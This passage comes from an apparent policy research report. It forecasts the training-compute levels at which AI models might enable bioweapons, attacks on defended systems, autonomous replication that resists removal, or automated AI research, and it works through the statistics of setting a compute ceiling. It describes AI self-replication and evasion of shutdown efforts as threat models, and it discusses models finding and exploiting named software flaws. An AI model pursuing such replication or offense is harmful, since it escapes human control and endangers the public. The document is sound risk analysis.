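A biological design model produces a sequence, and turning that into a weapon takes much more work. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that a model like ESM3 could make four of them easier. They describe their judgments as subjective and cite other researchers who think current tools are unlikely to add to the real-world risk. Even if they are right about all four steps, a model that makes a step easier doesn't complete it, and someone still has to do the laboratory work.

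That work is slow, partly because most designs fail. In one experiment, described by ScienceBlog, researchers used an AI model to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Sixteen designs worked, a success rate of about 5.6%, so the team must have tested nearly 290. Making large DNA molecules and putting them into living cells is also expensive and time-consuming, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI model*. A group with a design model but no skilled laboratory staff would probably make no progress.

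Design models also have little to do with the biological level chosen for the first crossing, which is helping someone with basic training make a *known* agent. That needs no new design. Such a person lacks practical guidance, which a protein model can't give. The more likely low-compute route to this level is a small general model that has learned from a larger one.

Biological design models matter more for novel weapons, where the people involved are already skilled. Researchers used to treat these models separately from language models, which made existing knowledge available to more people, while biological models helped experts do things that nobody could do before. Righetti and colleagues argue that this division is breaking down because language-model agents can now operate some biological models. A novice could then use a tool that once required an expert, and an expert could test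 far more designs.

An agent and a design tool together form a third route, which requires both models:

joined route = max(agent's compute, design tool's compute)

Suppose a general model would need 10²⁸ FLOP of training compute to reach the novel-weapon level alone, and a design tool could never reach it alone. If an agent trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could reach it by using a design tool trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, the crossing point would fall to 10²⁶ FLOP. These numbers are invented, but the structure is realistic, so testing the agent and the tool separately could miss the crossing.

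In March 2026, Righetti and colleagues also found that coding agents reduce the skill needed to adapt biological models, which weakens safeguards that rely on this work being difficult.

A general model can also be trained on specialized data. Epoch AI points out that a language model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically uses about ten trillion tokens, so its data could include every known protein sequence (about 7 billion) and still consist mostly of text. It is unclear whether such a model would match a specialized one, but a forecast that treats the general and specialized routes as entirely separate will leave it out.

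### Small models in expert-built systems

In cyber offense, the argument about small models began with AISLE, a security company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it showcased several flaws that the model had found. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, tested whether cheaper models could find two of them. It concluded that the advantage lies in the system around the model, which is also AISLE's sales pitch. But the company published the prompts and answers, so others can check them.

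Fort gave eight models the function that contained the flaw and asked each one, in a single request, to look for security problems. The models couldn't run code or use other tools. All eight found one of the flaws, a 17-year-old error in the operating system FreeBSD, where the program copies data without checking that it fits. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token. If its training used as many tokens as Llama 3.1 405B's, it took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, thousands of times less than the rough figures for Mythos Preview.

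Finding the other flaw, a 27-year-old error in OpenBSD, requires careful reasoning about how numbers overflow. Only GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, while Kimi K2 got part of it. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

Rankings changed again on a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, but GPT-OSS-120b and many larger commercial models did not. Fort concludes that no model is consistently the best at security work. One model's failure is therefore weak evidence of what other models of the same size can do, which matters when estimating a crossing point. However, the Java test dates from May 2025, and newer large models such as Opus 4.6 pass it.

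After publication, a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort then ran the repaired code through seven models, six of them three times and one once. Every model except GPT-OSS-120b reported a flaw at least once, and 13 of the 19 runs were false alarms.

False alarms matter because most code has no serious flaw. Suppose one function in 1,000 has one and a model always finds it, but also flags 68% of sound functions (13 in 19). Scanning 1,000 functions would then produce one real finding and about 680 false ones. This exaggerates the problem, since code that resembles a known flaw is unusually hard to judge, and Fort's prompt may have encouraged the models to find something. But even at a much lower rate, false findings would far outnumber real ones.

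Outside firms confirmed 90.8% of the 1,900 Mythos findings they reviewed, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. This figure doesn't allow a like-for-like comparison, because Mythos worked within a system that tests its own findings, and nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119 candidates.

### How much isolating the code helps

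The main objection to AISLE's tests is that Fort had already done much of the work by giving the models the right function, often with a hint about what to consider. Mythos had to find the flaws in a large body of code. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a fully autonomous search.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much this help matters. Semgrep also sells code-scanning software, so it has a commercial interest in the result. It tested five models eight times on each flaw, first with the whole file and then with only the relevant function. The table shows how often three of them, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reported all or part of the right flaw as their main finding.

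| Flaw | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 runs | 24 of 24 runs |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 runs | 16 of 24 runs |

Semgrep stresses in its summary that no model found either flaw reliably without very revealing hints. Its results with the function alone support AISLE more than that suggests, at least for the FreeBSD flaw, which Qwen 3.6-plus also identified in seven of eight runs. Both companies' experiments support the conclusion that models can often recognize a flaw once someone has isolated the code, but that finding the right place to look is much harder. In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, a programmer reports that several models can identify each of nine Mythos findings when told where to look. But the programmer included only flaws that Opus could identify in this way, which partly guaranteed the result.

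Whether this objection defeats the low-compute route depends on how much of the isolating a program can do. Simple software can split a project into functions and send each one to a small model. At GPT-OSS-20b's price of $0.11 per million tokens, checking a million functions of 3,000 tokens each would cost about $330. But if the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would have 10,000 false reports to check. At half an hour each, that would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. Sorting the reports would therefore cost more than generating them, and a small model would need either skilled people or a good automatic test to do the sorting.

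Such systems do seem to work for some kinds of flaw. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* looked at flaws that let one user reach another user's records. Mythos ranked 15th of 17 configurations by share of known flaws found, and an open-weight model that cost $4.29 a run beat it on both that measure and accuracy. However, Semgrep scored Mythos with a different method from the others, and Mythos was searching for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

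*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that AISLE's system found six flaws in curl within days of Mythos and an OpenAI tool reporting none. AISLE uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the result is better evidence for the system than for small models.

Neither company showed a small model carrying out an attack. Fort asked models only to describe how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. None came up with the method Mythos had used to get around a size limit. Several proposed alternatives, but Fort didn't test them. Fort accepts that Mythos stands out for this kind of inventive engineering, and Semgrep's *Mythos* also describes building exploits as the model's biggest advance. The capability level for cyber offense requires even more, since the model has to carry out a whole attack on a well-defended system without human help.

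It is unclear how that last condition applies to a system built by experts, because the software already includes their help. It seems reasonable to count the software as part of the available methods if anyone can obtain it and run it unchanged against a new target. If an expert has to adapt it to each target or sort its findings, the attack still depends on human help, and the small model hasn't reached the level.

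### What changes in the brackets

No small or specialized model has demonstrably reached any of the full capability levels. For each level, the table gives a judgment and the lower end of the 80% bracket before and after allowing for a low-compute route.

| Capability level | Most likely low-compute route | Status | Lower end before (FLOP) | Lower end after (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Small general model taught by a larger one | Plausible | 9 × 10²³ | 9 × 10²³ |
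| Cyberattacks on well-defended critical systems | The same, perhaps inside an expert-built system | Plausible | 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Replication despite organized efforts to stop it | Small general model taught by a larger one | Plausible | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Replacing a leading developer's research staff | None identified | Unsupported | 7 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ |

The compute range for the biological capability already extends below the compute of the largest ESM3, so it needs no further adjustment for small or specialized models. An agent using a design tool is a plausible route to novel weapons, but this report's definition of the first crossing doesn't include that level of capability. In automated research, small models may take over many individual tasks, but there is no fully capable model for them to learn from, and no evidence that a system of small models can choose what to investigate.

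The changes for cyber offense and replication come from the formula at the start, assuming a 10% chance that a low-compute route exists. If it does, the median compute it requires is 10²⁵ FLOP for cyber offense and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for replication, both with a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude. All these inputs are guesses, and the 10% matters most. For cyber offense, a 5% chance would put the lower end at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a 20% chance would put it at about 9 × 10²⁴. Testing whether a small model can complete a defended cyber range, with the best available software around it, would therefore be more useful to whoever sets the ceiling than another test of the largest model.

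## Judging how far the four crossing points move together

The brackets so far treat each capability separately, but the first crossing also depends on how the errors in the four estimates are related. If cyber offense turned out to need ten times less compute than expected, should we also lower the estimate for biological weapons?

A ceiling depends on the correlation between our errors in estimating the crossing points, which can't be inferred from benchmark scores alone, even though models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in training compute adds exactly ten points to a model's score on a virology test and on a hacking test, so that the two scores are perfectly correlated. Suppose also that the danger in each domain begins at an unknown threshold between 40 and 80 points, and that learning one threshold would tell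 us nothing about the other. Then the two crossing points are independent, and each is uncertain over four orders of magnitude of compute.

Even if two abilities are unrelated, our estimates of both crossing points may rest on the same guess about how much compute a company used. If that guess is wrong, both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

### How closely test scores agree

Epoch AI has compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

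This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores, so the index can compare models that took different tests. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the original version of the index explained 71% of the variation in scores on average.

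Factor analysis estimates how many underlying dimensions are needed to explain a table of scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied it to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used a related method on a wider set of tests, and its first component accounted for only about half of the variance. A second component was borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and advanced math, and the top five were all versions of Claude.

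The number of dimensions found depends partly on the statistical rule used. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites earlier studies that found either three or eight factors. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined more than 4,000 open models in *AI Cartography* and settled on one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. They also found that larger models don't improve evenly, and that gains on one benchmark can accompany losses on another.

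*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) suggests that coding ability and general knowledge are nearly independent, but it has too little data to show this. Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult general knowledge, but accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common. With five models, a measured correlation of 0.04 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

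These studies also cover few dangerous skills. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a cyber version. That version can show a sudden jump, such as the one in exploit development with Mythos Preview. It can't show whether cyber skill grows faster than general ability over the long run, because Epoch AI scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace. An early version of Mythos Preview has a cyber score but no general one, so the index doesn't show how much of that jump was specific to cyber.

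### Why mixing old and new models inflates the correlation

Newer models are better at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show high correlations even if the skills have little else in common. Suppose that equal numbers of models from 2024 and 2026 take two tests. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two tests are uncorrelated. The 2026 models score 20 points higher on both tests, on average. The gap between the years then adds a variance of 10² = 100 to each test, and the same amount to the covariance between them, so the correlation in the pooled sample is

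100 / (100 + 5²) = 0.8

Epoch AI warns that this effect applies to its own figures. Its results for METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test.

Researchers can reduce the effect by removing the trend from each benchmark and correlating what is left. Krakauer and Zhu removed the trend over release date. Kearns (2026) removed the fitted effect of model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, and Zhu reports the result.

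| Study | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks | Mean correlation | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Krakauer, 5 benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component | 90% | 77% |
| Kearns | Mean correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Zhu, 12 benchmarks | Common variance explained by the first factor | 74.5% | 59.6% |

The samples are small. Krakauer had 19 models with complete data, and Zhu had 96 configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings. The 95% interval for the drop in Zhu's study runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so there may have been no drop. But a good deal of correlation seems to remain, meaning that a model that is unusually good for its date or size on one test tends to be unusually good on others.

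Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why AI abilities improve together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them because customers want them. In the deep world, a surprising crossing point for cyber offense should also change our estimate for biology. In the contingent world it should change that estimate much less, and a developer could hold back one dangerous ability by not paying to improve it.

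The evidence is mixed. Developers are buying large amounts of specialized training data, which suggests that skills don't transfer well enough to make it unnecessary. But Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that they probably never trained on. Epoch AI still treated the question as open in August.

### From test scores to crossing points

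A simple model shows which part of the problem test scores can help with. Say that a model trained with C FLOP has an ability in domain i of

b × log C + e + dᵢ

Here b is the gain per order of magnitude of compute, e is a general error that affects every domain, and dᵢ is how far the domain departs from general ability. If the danger begins at ability aᵢ, the crossing point is

log Tᵢ = (aᵢ − e − dᵢ) / b

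Test scores are evidence about dᵢ but not about aᵢ, the skill that the danger requires. High correlations suggest that dᵢ is small. Self-copying, for example, is a dangerous skill that correlated at 0.694 with general ability in Pan and colleagues' tests, but we can't infer from that correlation how much skill a model would need to survive organized efforts to remove it.

We can now group the errors by whether all four domains share them:

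log Tᵢ = best estimate + shared error + domain-specific error

If the errors are independent of each other, two crossing points vary together only through the shared error. For two capabilities with equally large domain-specific errors, this gives

correlation = shared variance / (shared variance + domain-specific variance)

Suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 0.84 orders of magnitude and the domain-specific error 0.55. The variances are 0.71 and 0.30, so the correlation between the two crossing points is 0.71 / 1.01, or 0.70. The total standard deviation is 1.0, as in the invented forecast used earlier. If we then learned that cyber offense takes a tenth of the compute in its median estimate, we should lower the median for the other capability by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five.

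### A lesson from reactor safety

Nuclear engineers call this kind of dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. It arises when analysts estimate the failure rates of several similar parts from the same data. The parts may fail independently, but if the data lead analysts to underestimate one failure rate, they will underestimate the others too. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) explain the correlation for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (PRAs are probabilistic risk assessments), drawing on a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan.

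One of their examples has two valves, and the system fails only if neither opens. The analysts don't know each valve's failure probability X exactly, but its mean is 0.0015. Treating the valves as unrelated gives the system a mean failure probability of 0.0015², or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. But X is the same unknown number for both valves, so the correct value is the mean of X², which is 6.0 × 10⁻⁶, or 2.7 times as high. Ignoring the correlation therefore understates the risk for the valves, but it overstates the risk for a ceiling, because a single crossing below the ceiling is enough for failure.

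Drouin and colleagues distinguish state-of-knowledge correlation from common-cause failure, where one event disables several parts at once. An analysis has to include both, because accounting for one doesn't account for the other. For crossing points, a common cause would be something like a new training method that reduces the compute needed to reach every capability. A state-of-knowledge correlation exists even without such an event.

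The lower ends of the estimates for cyber offense, replication and automated research all come from Epoch AI's speculative figure for the compute used to train Opus 4. If that figure is twice the true one, all three are too high by the same factor. The biology bracket would probably move too, because it uses the figures for both Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

Drouin and colleagues handle a shared unknown in reactors by drawing one value for it in each round of a simulation and using that value for every part that depends on it. A simulation of the crossing points should likewise draw one value per round for each shared error, apply it to all four capabilities, and draw the domain-specific errors separately.

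### How large the shared part is

Nobody has measured the shared error, but we can estimate it roughly from its parts. In the table, we assume the evidence is one year old.

| Source of error | Shared by all four? | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train the reference models | Mostly | 0.34 | Epoch AI's average error, a factor of 2.2 |
| Fall in compute needed since the tests | Mostly | 0.55 | Ho's interval, twofold to fiftyfold a year |
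| Elicitation, and the link from compute to general ability | Mostly | 0.54 | A guess |
| Domain data, skill required, real-world bottlenecks and defenses | No | 0.55 | A guess |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the first three rows give √(0.34² + 0.55² + 0.54²) ≈ 0.84. The guess of 0.54 corresponds to a factor of about 3.5, which is modest given that post-training enhancements alone can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute.

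The 0.55 for domain-specific error looks too small, at least for biology. One uncertainty specific to biology is whether Anthropic's precaution or the laboratory trial is the better guide to known weapons. With December 2026 methods, the midpoints of the two brackets differ by a factor of about 18, or 1.26 orders of magnitude. If each is equally likely to be right, this uncertainty alone contributes a standard deviation of 0.63. The other domains have their own unknowns, since cyber offense depends on how well defenders patch their systems, replication on identity checks and monitoring, and automated research on how many chips are available for experiments.

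The brackets provide a rough check, because an 80% interval on a bell curve is 2.56 standard deviations wide. After the allowance for small models, they imply total standard deviations of about 1.2 for known biological weapons, 1.0 for cyber offense, 1.8 for replication and 1.2 for automated research. When the totals differ, the correlation is the shared variance divided by the product of the two total standard deviations. Keeping the shared error at 0.84 gives these values:

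| | Cyber offense | Autonomous replication | Automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Cyber offense | | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Autonomous replication | | | 0.32 |

Replication has the lowest correlations with the other three crossing points because most of its uncertainty is about defenses that nobody has tested. More accurate information about the compute used for Opus 4 would improve the replication estimate only slightly.

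The cyber bracket suggests a problem with the method. Before the allowance for small models, it was two orders of magnitude wide, which implies a total standard deviation of 0.78. That is smaller than the shared error alone, which is impossible if the errors are independent. Either the bracket was too narrow, or the shared error is smaller for cyber offense because the evidence is only months old and needs less adjustment for better methods. Both explanations are plausible. Correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 seem defensible, so a result that holds only at one end of that range is not reliable.

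The correlation should also rise as we look further ahead. If the same unknown rate of efficiency gains continues for two more years, the error in that rate builds up over three years instead of one, and the standard deviation of the resulting error grows from 0.55 to 1.65. With the other errors in the table unchanged, the correlation rises from 0.70 to about 0.91. This assumes that one rate applies to all four capabilities, which could stop being true if, for example, a new biological dataset became available.

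### Whether automated research pulls the others forward

So far we have related the crossing points only through our errors. Automated AI research could also lower the other three directly, because a model that replaces a research staff would find training methods that need less compute. This possibility seems to lower the first crossing.

That conclusion is mistaken for full automation. Suppose automated research crosses first, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and cyber offense would have been next at 3 × 10²⁸. The new methods then cut the compute needed for cyber offense tenfold, to 3 × 10²⁷. The first crossing stays at 10²⁷, because it happened before those methods existed, but the gap to the second shrinks from a factor of 30 to a factor of 3. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year and nothing else changes, governments would have about eight months between the two dangers instead of two years.

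If cyber offense crosses first instead, say at 10²⁶ FLOP, automated research again arrives too late to change the lowest crossing point. The order affects how to respond to a crossing, but not how low a compute ceiling must be to prevent all four.

This holds only for a ceiling that is already in force and low enough. If a developer trains an automated researcher before the ceiling takes effect, or by breaking the rules, the resulting methods can spread to everyone. The other three crossing points would then fall, perhaps below a ceiling that had been safe.

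Partial automation is different because it comes before any model can replace the staff, so it can lower all four crossing points before we reach them. It may already be doing so. Cotra's reasoning implies that Anthropic's methods are improving two to three times as fast as before. If methods everywhere improved 2.5 times as fast as Ho's best guess, the compute needed would fall by 2.5 orders of magnitude a year instead of one. That is well above the top of Ho's interval, which is 1.7 orders of magnitude (fiftyfold) a year. After one year, every crossing point, including the lowest, would be 1.5 orders of magnitude below where we expected it.

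The real effect is probably smaller and less even. Not every developer has Anthropic's models or chips, and a ceiling would prevent researchers from testing new methods in the largest runs. AI also helps most with work that a computer can check, so it may speed up progress in cyber offense more than in biology, where data and laboratory work often limit progress. Still, the four crossing points largely share the effect, so the simplest way to include it is to widen the uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains, especially on the fast side. A separate effect for full automation isn't needed, because that danger comes too late to change the first crossing.

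The Epoch Capabilities Index could help detect such a speedup, since a faster rise in general ability would raise scores on many benchmarks at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* presents this as one of the method's uses. But unless developers disclose their compute, outsiders can't tell from the index whether a rise came from better methods or larger training runs. Epoch AI would also like tests of AI research itself as an earlier warning, but realistic tests need many chips, and the most important research happens inside companies, where outsiders can't observe it well.

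## Calculating the distribution of the first crossing

We now have a forecast for each crossing point and a rough idea of how far the forecast errors move together. To combine them, write Fᵢ(c) for the probability that capability i needs c FLOP of training compute or less. A ceiling at c fails if even one of the four capabilities does, so the probability of failure is

F_min(c) = 1 − P(T₁, T₂, T₃ and T₄ are all above c)

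M. Barnett gives two conditions for a training compute threshold to work: advanced models must need large clusters that inspectors can monitor, and the models that developers can train below the threshold must be harmless. F_min(c), the distribution of the first crossing, is the probability that the second condition fails for a threshold set at c. This calculation assumes that the first condition holds, although developers may learn to spread one large training run over many small, unmonitored clusters.

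A brief literature search found no published estimate of this combined distribution. The closest work, by Anterola and colleagues, treats cyber, biology and AI research separately. For biology, it still lacks expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

### Limits on what correlation can change

If the four crossing points are independent, the probability that all of them lie above the ceiling is a simple product:

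F_min(c) = 1 − (1 − F₁(c)) × (1 − F₂(c)) × (1 − F₃(c)) × (1 − F₄(c))

Otherwise the exact answer depends on how the crossing points are related, but two limits hold in every case:

largest Fᵢ(c) ≤ F_min(c) ≤ F₁(c) + F₂(c) + F₃(c) + F₄(c)

The probability that the ceiling fails is at least the probability that the riskiest capability crosses below it. It is at most the sum of the four capabilities' probabilities, because the sum counts a case more than once if several capabilities cross below the ceiling together. The sum can't exceed four times the largest probability, so dependence changes the probability of failure at a given ceiling by at most a factor of four. The range is often much narrower. If the four probabilities are 10%, 1%, 1% and 1%, the probability that the ceiling fails is between 10% and 13%.

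Structural engineers have the same problem with a series system, which fails when any one of its parts fails, like a chain. Cornell's *Bounds on the Reliability of Structural Systems* (1967) is an early treatment. Engineers often use the independent case as the upper limit, which is right as long as the failures don't tend to avoid each other. In 1979 Ditlevsen published narrower bounds, which also use the probability Fᵢⱼ that parts i and j both fail. Zhao, Zhong and Ang (2007), in *Estimating Joint Failure Probability of Series Structural Systems*, give them in this form:

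lower bound = F₁ + Σ max(Fᵢ − Σ Fᵢⱼ, 0)

upper bound = Σ Fᵢ − Σ (largest Fᵢⱼ)

Both bounds add the parts one at a time. Each new part i adds its own probability of failure, minus its overlap with the earlier parts j. The lower bound subtracts every pairwise overlap, which may be too much, while the upper bound subtracts only the largest one.

Zhao and colleagues apply this to a structure with four failure modes, with a correlation of 0.86 between every pair. The individual probabilities are about 0.62%, 0.62%, 0.13% and 0.02%. For the probability of at least one failure, the simple bounds are 0.62% and 1.39%, Ditlevsen's bounds are 0.94% and 1.15%, and numerical integration gives 0.99%. The pairwise bounds are useful for four dangerous capabilities because an expert can answer questions about two capabilities much more easily than questions about all four.

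For normal distributions, raising the correlations while holding everything else fixed makes the variables more likely to all stay above their thresholds, which lowers F_min. This result is Slepian's inequality. Slepian (1962), in *One-Sided Barrier Problem*, proved it for thresholds at the mean and explained that a random process with larger covariances "hangs together" more, so it is more likely to keep the same sign. *Path Decompositions of Sparse Graphs via Gaussian Sweeps and Faster Exponential Algorithms* (2026) uses the inequality with a separate threshold for each variable, which we need when capabilities have different medians. The inequality can fail for distributions that aren't normal.

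Slepian also gives formulas for small numbers of variables. If two capabilities both have their medians at the ceiling, the probability that both lie above it is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.7 this is 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one lies below the ceiling, compared with 75% if they are independent. No formula in elementary functions exists for more than three variables, so four capabilities require numerical calculation.

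### Four capabilities with the same forecast

Suppose each of the four crossing points has the invented forecast from earlier, a normal distribution over the exponent with a median of 10²⁷ FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The correlation of 0.7 in the table below is the illustrative value from the previous section, at the top of the range that seemed defensible.

| Correlation between every pair | 5% quantile of the first crossing (FLOP) | Median of the first crossing (FLOP) |
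|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^25.36, or 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| 0.7 | 10^24.92, or 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 10^26.4 |
| 0 | 10^24.77, or 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |

We can work out the middle row by hand. Write each exponent as

log Tᵢ = 27 + √0.7 × X + √0.3 × Xᵢ

where X is the shared error, the Xᵢ are the domain-specific errors, and all of them are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared error moves all four crossing points by the same amount, so it also moves the lowest one by that amount. That leaves only the lowest of the four independent Xᵢ, which has a mean of −1.03 and a variance of 0.49. Jones (1948), in *Exact Lower Moments of Order Statistics in Small Samples*, derived such values exactly for samples of up to four, and Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, showed how to get from independent variables to equally correlated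 ones. Putting the pieces together gives

mean = 27 − 1.03 × √0.3 = 26.436

variance = 0.7 + 0.49 × 0.3 = 0.847

The standard deviation is the square root of 0.847, or 0.920. If we treat the minimum as roughly normal, its 5% quantile is 26.436 − 1.645 × 0.920 = 24.92.

The minimum isn't exactly normal, so this needs a check. Ditlevsen and Madsen (2005), in *Structural Reliability Methods*, give an exact integral for equally correlated variables:

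P(all above c) = ∫ Φ((b + √ρ × x) / √(1 − ρ))⁴ φ(x) dx

Here b is the distance from the ceiling up to the median in standard deviations, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. For any fixed value x of the shared error, the four crossing points are independent, so we can raise a single probability to the fourth power and then average over x. Numerical integration also gives 10^24.92 FLOP. The hand method is a little less accurate at low correlations. When the crossing points are fully independent, it gives 10^24.82 FLOP instead of the correct 10^24.77.

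Going from perfect correlation to independence lowers the 5% quantile by 0.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about four. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the quantile only from 10^24.80 to 10^24.92. The median differs by an order of magnitude between perfect correlation and independence, so correlation matters more for predicting when the first dangerous capability will probably appear than for setting a cautious ceiling.

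The shift in compute also grows with the spread of the forecasts. If every forecast had a standard deviation of 1.8 orders of magnitude, as the one for autonomous replication does, going from perfect correlation to independence would lower the 5% quantile by slightly more than a factor of ten.

When the capabilities have different spreads and correlations, simulation is easier than integration. In each round of a simulation like the one described earlier, we record the lowest of the four crossing points. After 100,000 rounds, the 5,000th lowest value estimates the 5% quantile. The sampling error in a 5% probability is about 0.07 percentage points, far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

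### Whether very early crossings come together

A correlation of 0.7 makes less difference when the ceiling is lower, as the table shows for the same invented forecasts. The last column gives the chance that a particular capability lies below the ceiling, given that another does.

| Ceiling (FLOP) | One capability below | Any of four below, correlation 0.7 | Any of four below, independent | A second below, given one, correlation 0.7 |
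|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 50% | 73% | 94% | 75% |
| 10²⁵ | 2.3% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 32% |
| 10²⁴ | 0.13% | 0.43% | 0.54% | 17% |

At 10²⁷ FLOP, four correlated capabilities are about 1.5 times as risky as one. At 10²⁴ FLOP they are 3.2 times as risky, not far from the maximum of four. Ditlevsen and Madsen find the same pattern in structures. In one example, a frame can collapse in three ways, each with a probability of about 3 in 100,000. The correlations between the safety margins range from about 0.4 to 0.8, but ignoring them overstates the total probability of collapse by only about a tenth. Ditlevsen (1982), in *System Reliability Bounding by Conditioning*, likewise reports that the pairwise bounds are very narrow when most correlations are below about 0.5 and failure is unlikely. A government that tolerates a 5% risk can't ignore correlation altogether, because 5% isn't small enough.

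As the ceiling keeps falling, the last column approaches a value called the tail dependence. For normal distributions, this value is zero at any correlation below 1. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* points out that zero tail dependence doesn't make the variables independent. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the 17% chance is more than a hundred times the 0.13% we would expect if the two capabilities were unrelated.

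A Student t distribution looks like a normal one with fatter tails, and fewer "degrees of freedom" make the tails fatter. A formula in *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives a tail dependence of 0.39 for four degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.7. As the ceiling drops, the chance of a second crossing below it would then approach 39%, instead of falling to zero as it does with a normal distribution.

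*Investigating Extreme Dependences* (Malevergne and Sornette, 2002) examines a model much like ours, with a shared factor plus a separate error. The model has tail dependence if both parts follow a Student t distribution, but not if both are normal. For crossing points, the question is whether the shared error could be extremely large, for example because someone finds a training method that cuts the compute needed for every capability a thousandfold. That seems possible, but no data show how likely it is.

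For a given set of individual forecasts, tail dependence makes a low ceiling somewhat safer, because early crossings tend to occur together and so fewer cases contain one. Assuming normal dependence is therefore more cautious. But fat tails also make each capability more likely to appear very early, and that effect can be larger. If one crossing point follows a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, the chance that it lies below 10²⁴ FLOP rises fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.66%, which is more than any change in dependence could produce.

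### When a later capability or an unlikely route dominates

A capability with a higher median can be the one that limits the ceiling if its estimate is more uncertain. Suppose that automated research has a median of 10²⁸ FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, while cyber offense has a median of 10²⁷ FLOP and a standard deviation of 0.5. A ceiling of 10^25.5 FLOP is 2.5 / 1.5 = 1.67 standard deviations below the median for automated research, which gives that capability a 4.8% chance of having crossed. The same ceiling is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 standard deviations below the median for cyber offense, which has a 0.1% chance.

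Both capabilities have a 16% chance of having crossed their thresholds by 10^26.5 FLOP. Below that point, the capability we expect later is more likely to have crossed. Working only on the capability we expect first would be a mistake here, because nearly all the risk at a low compute ceiling would come from the later one.

An unlikely route has a similar effect. Return to the four identical forecasts with a correlation of 0.7, and add a specialized biological route with a median of 10²⁴ FLOP and a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. It exists with probability q, independently of everything else. If S(c) is the chance that the route needs c FLOP or less when it exists, the earlier formula for specialized routes gives a combined probability of

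1 − (1 − F_min(c)) × (1 − q × S(c))

| Chance that the route exists | 5% quantile of the first crossing (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10^24.9 |
| 10% | 10^23.9 |
| 30% | 10^23.0 |

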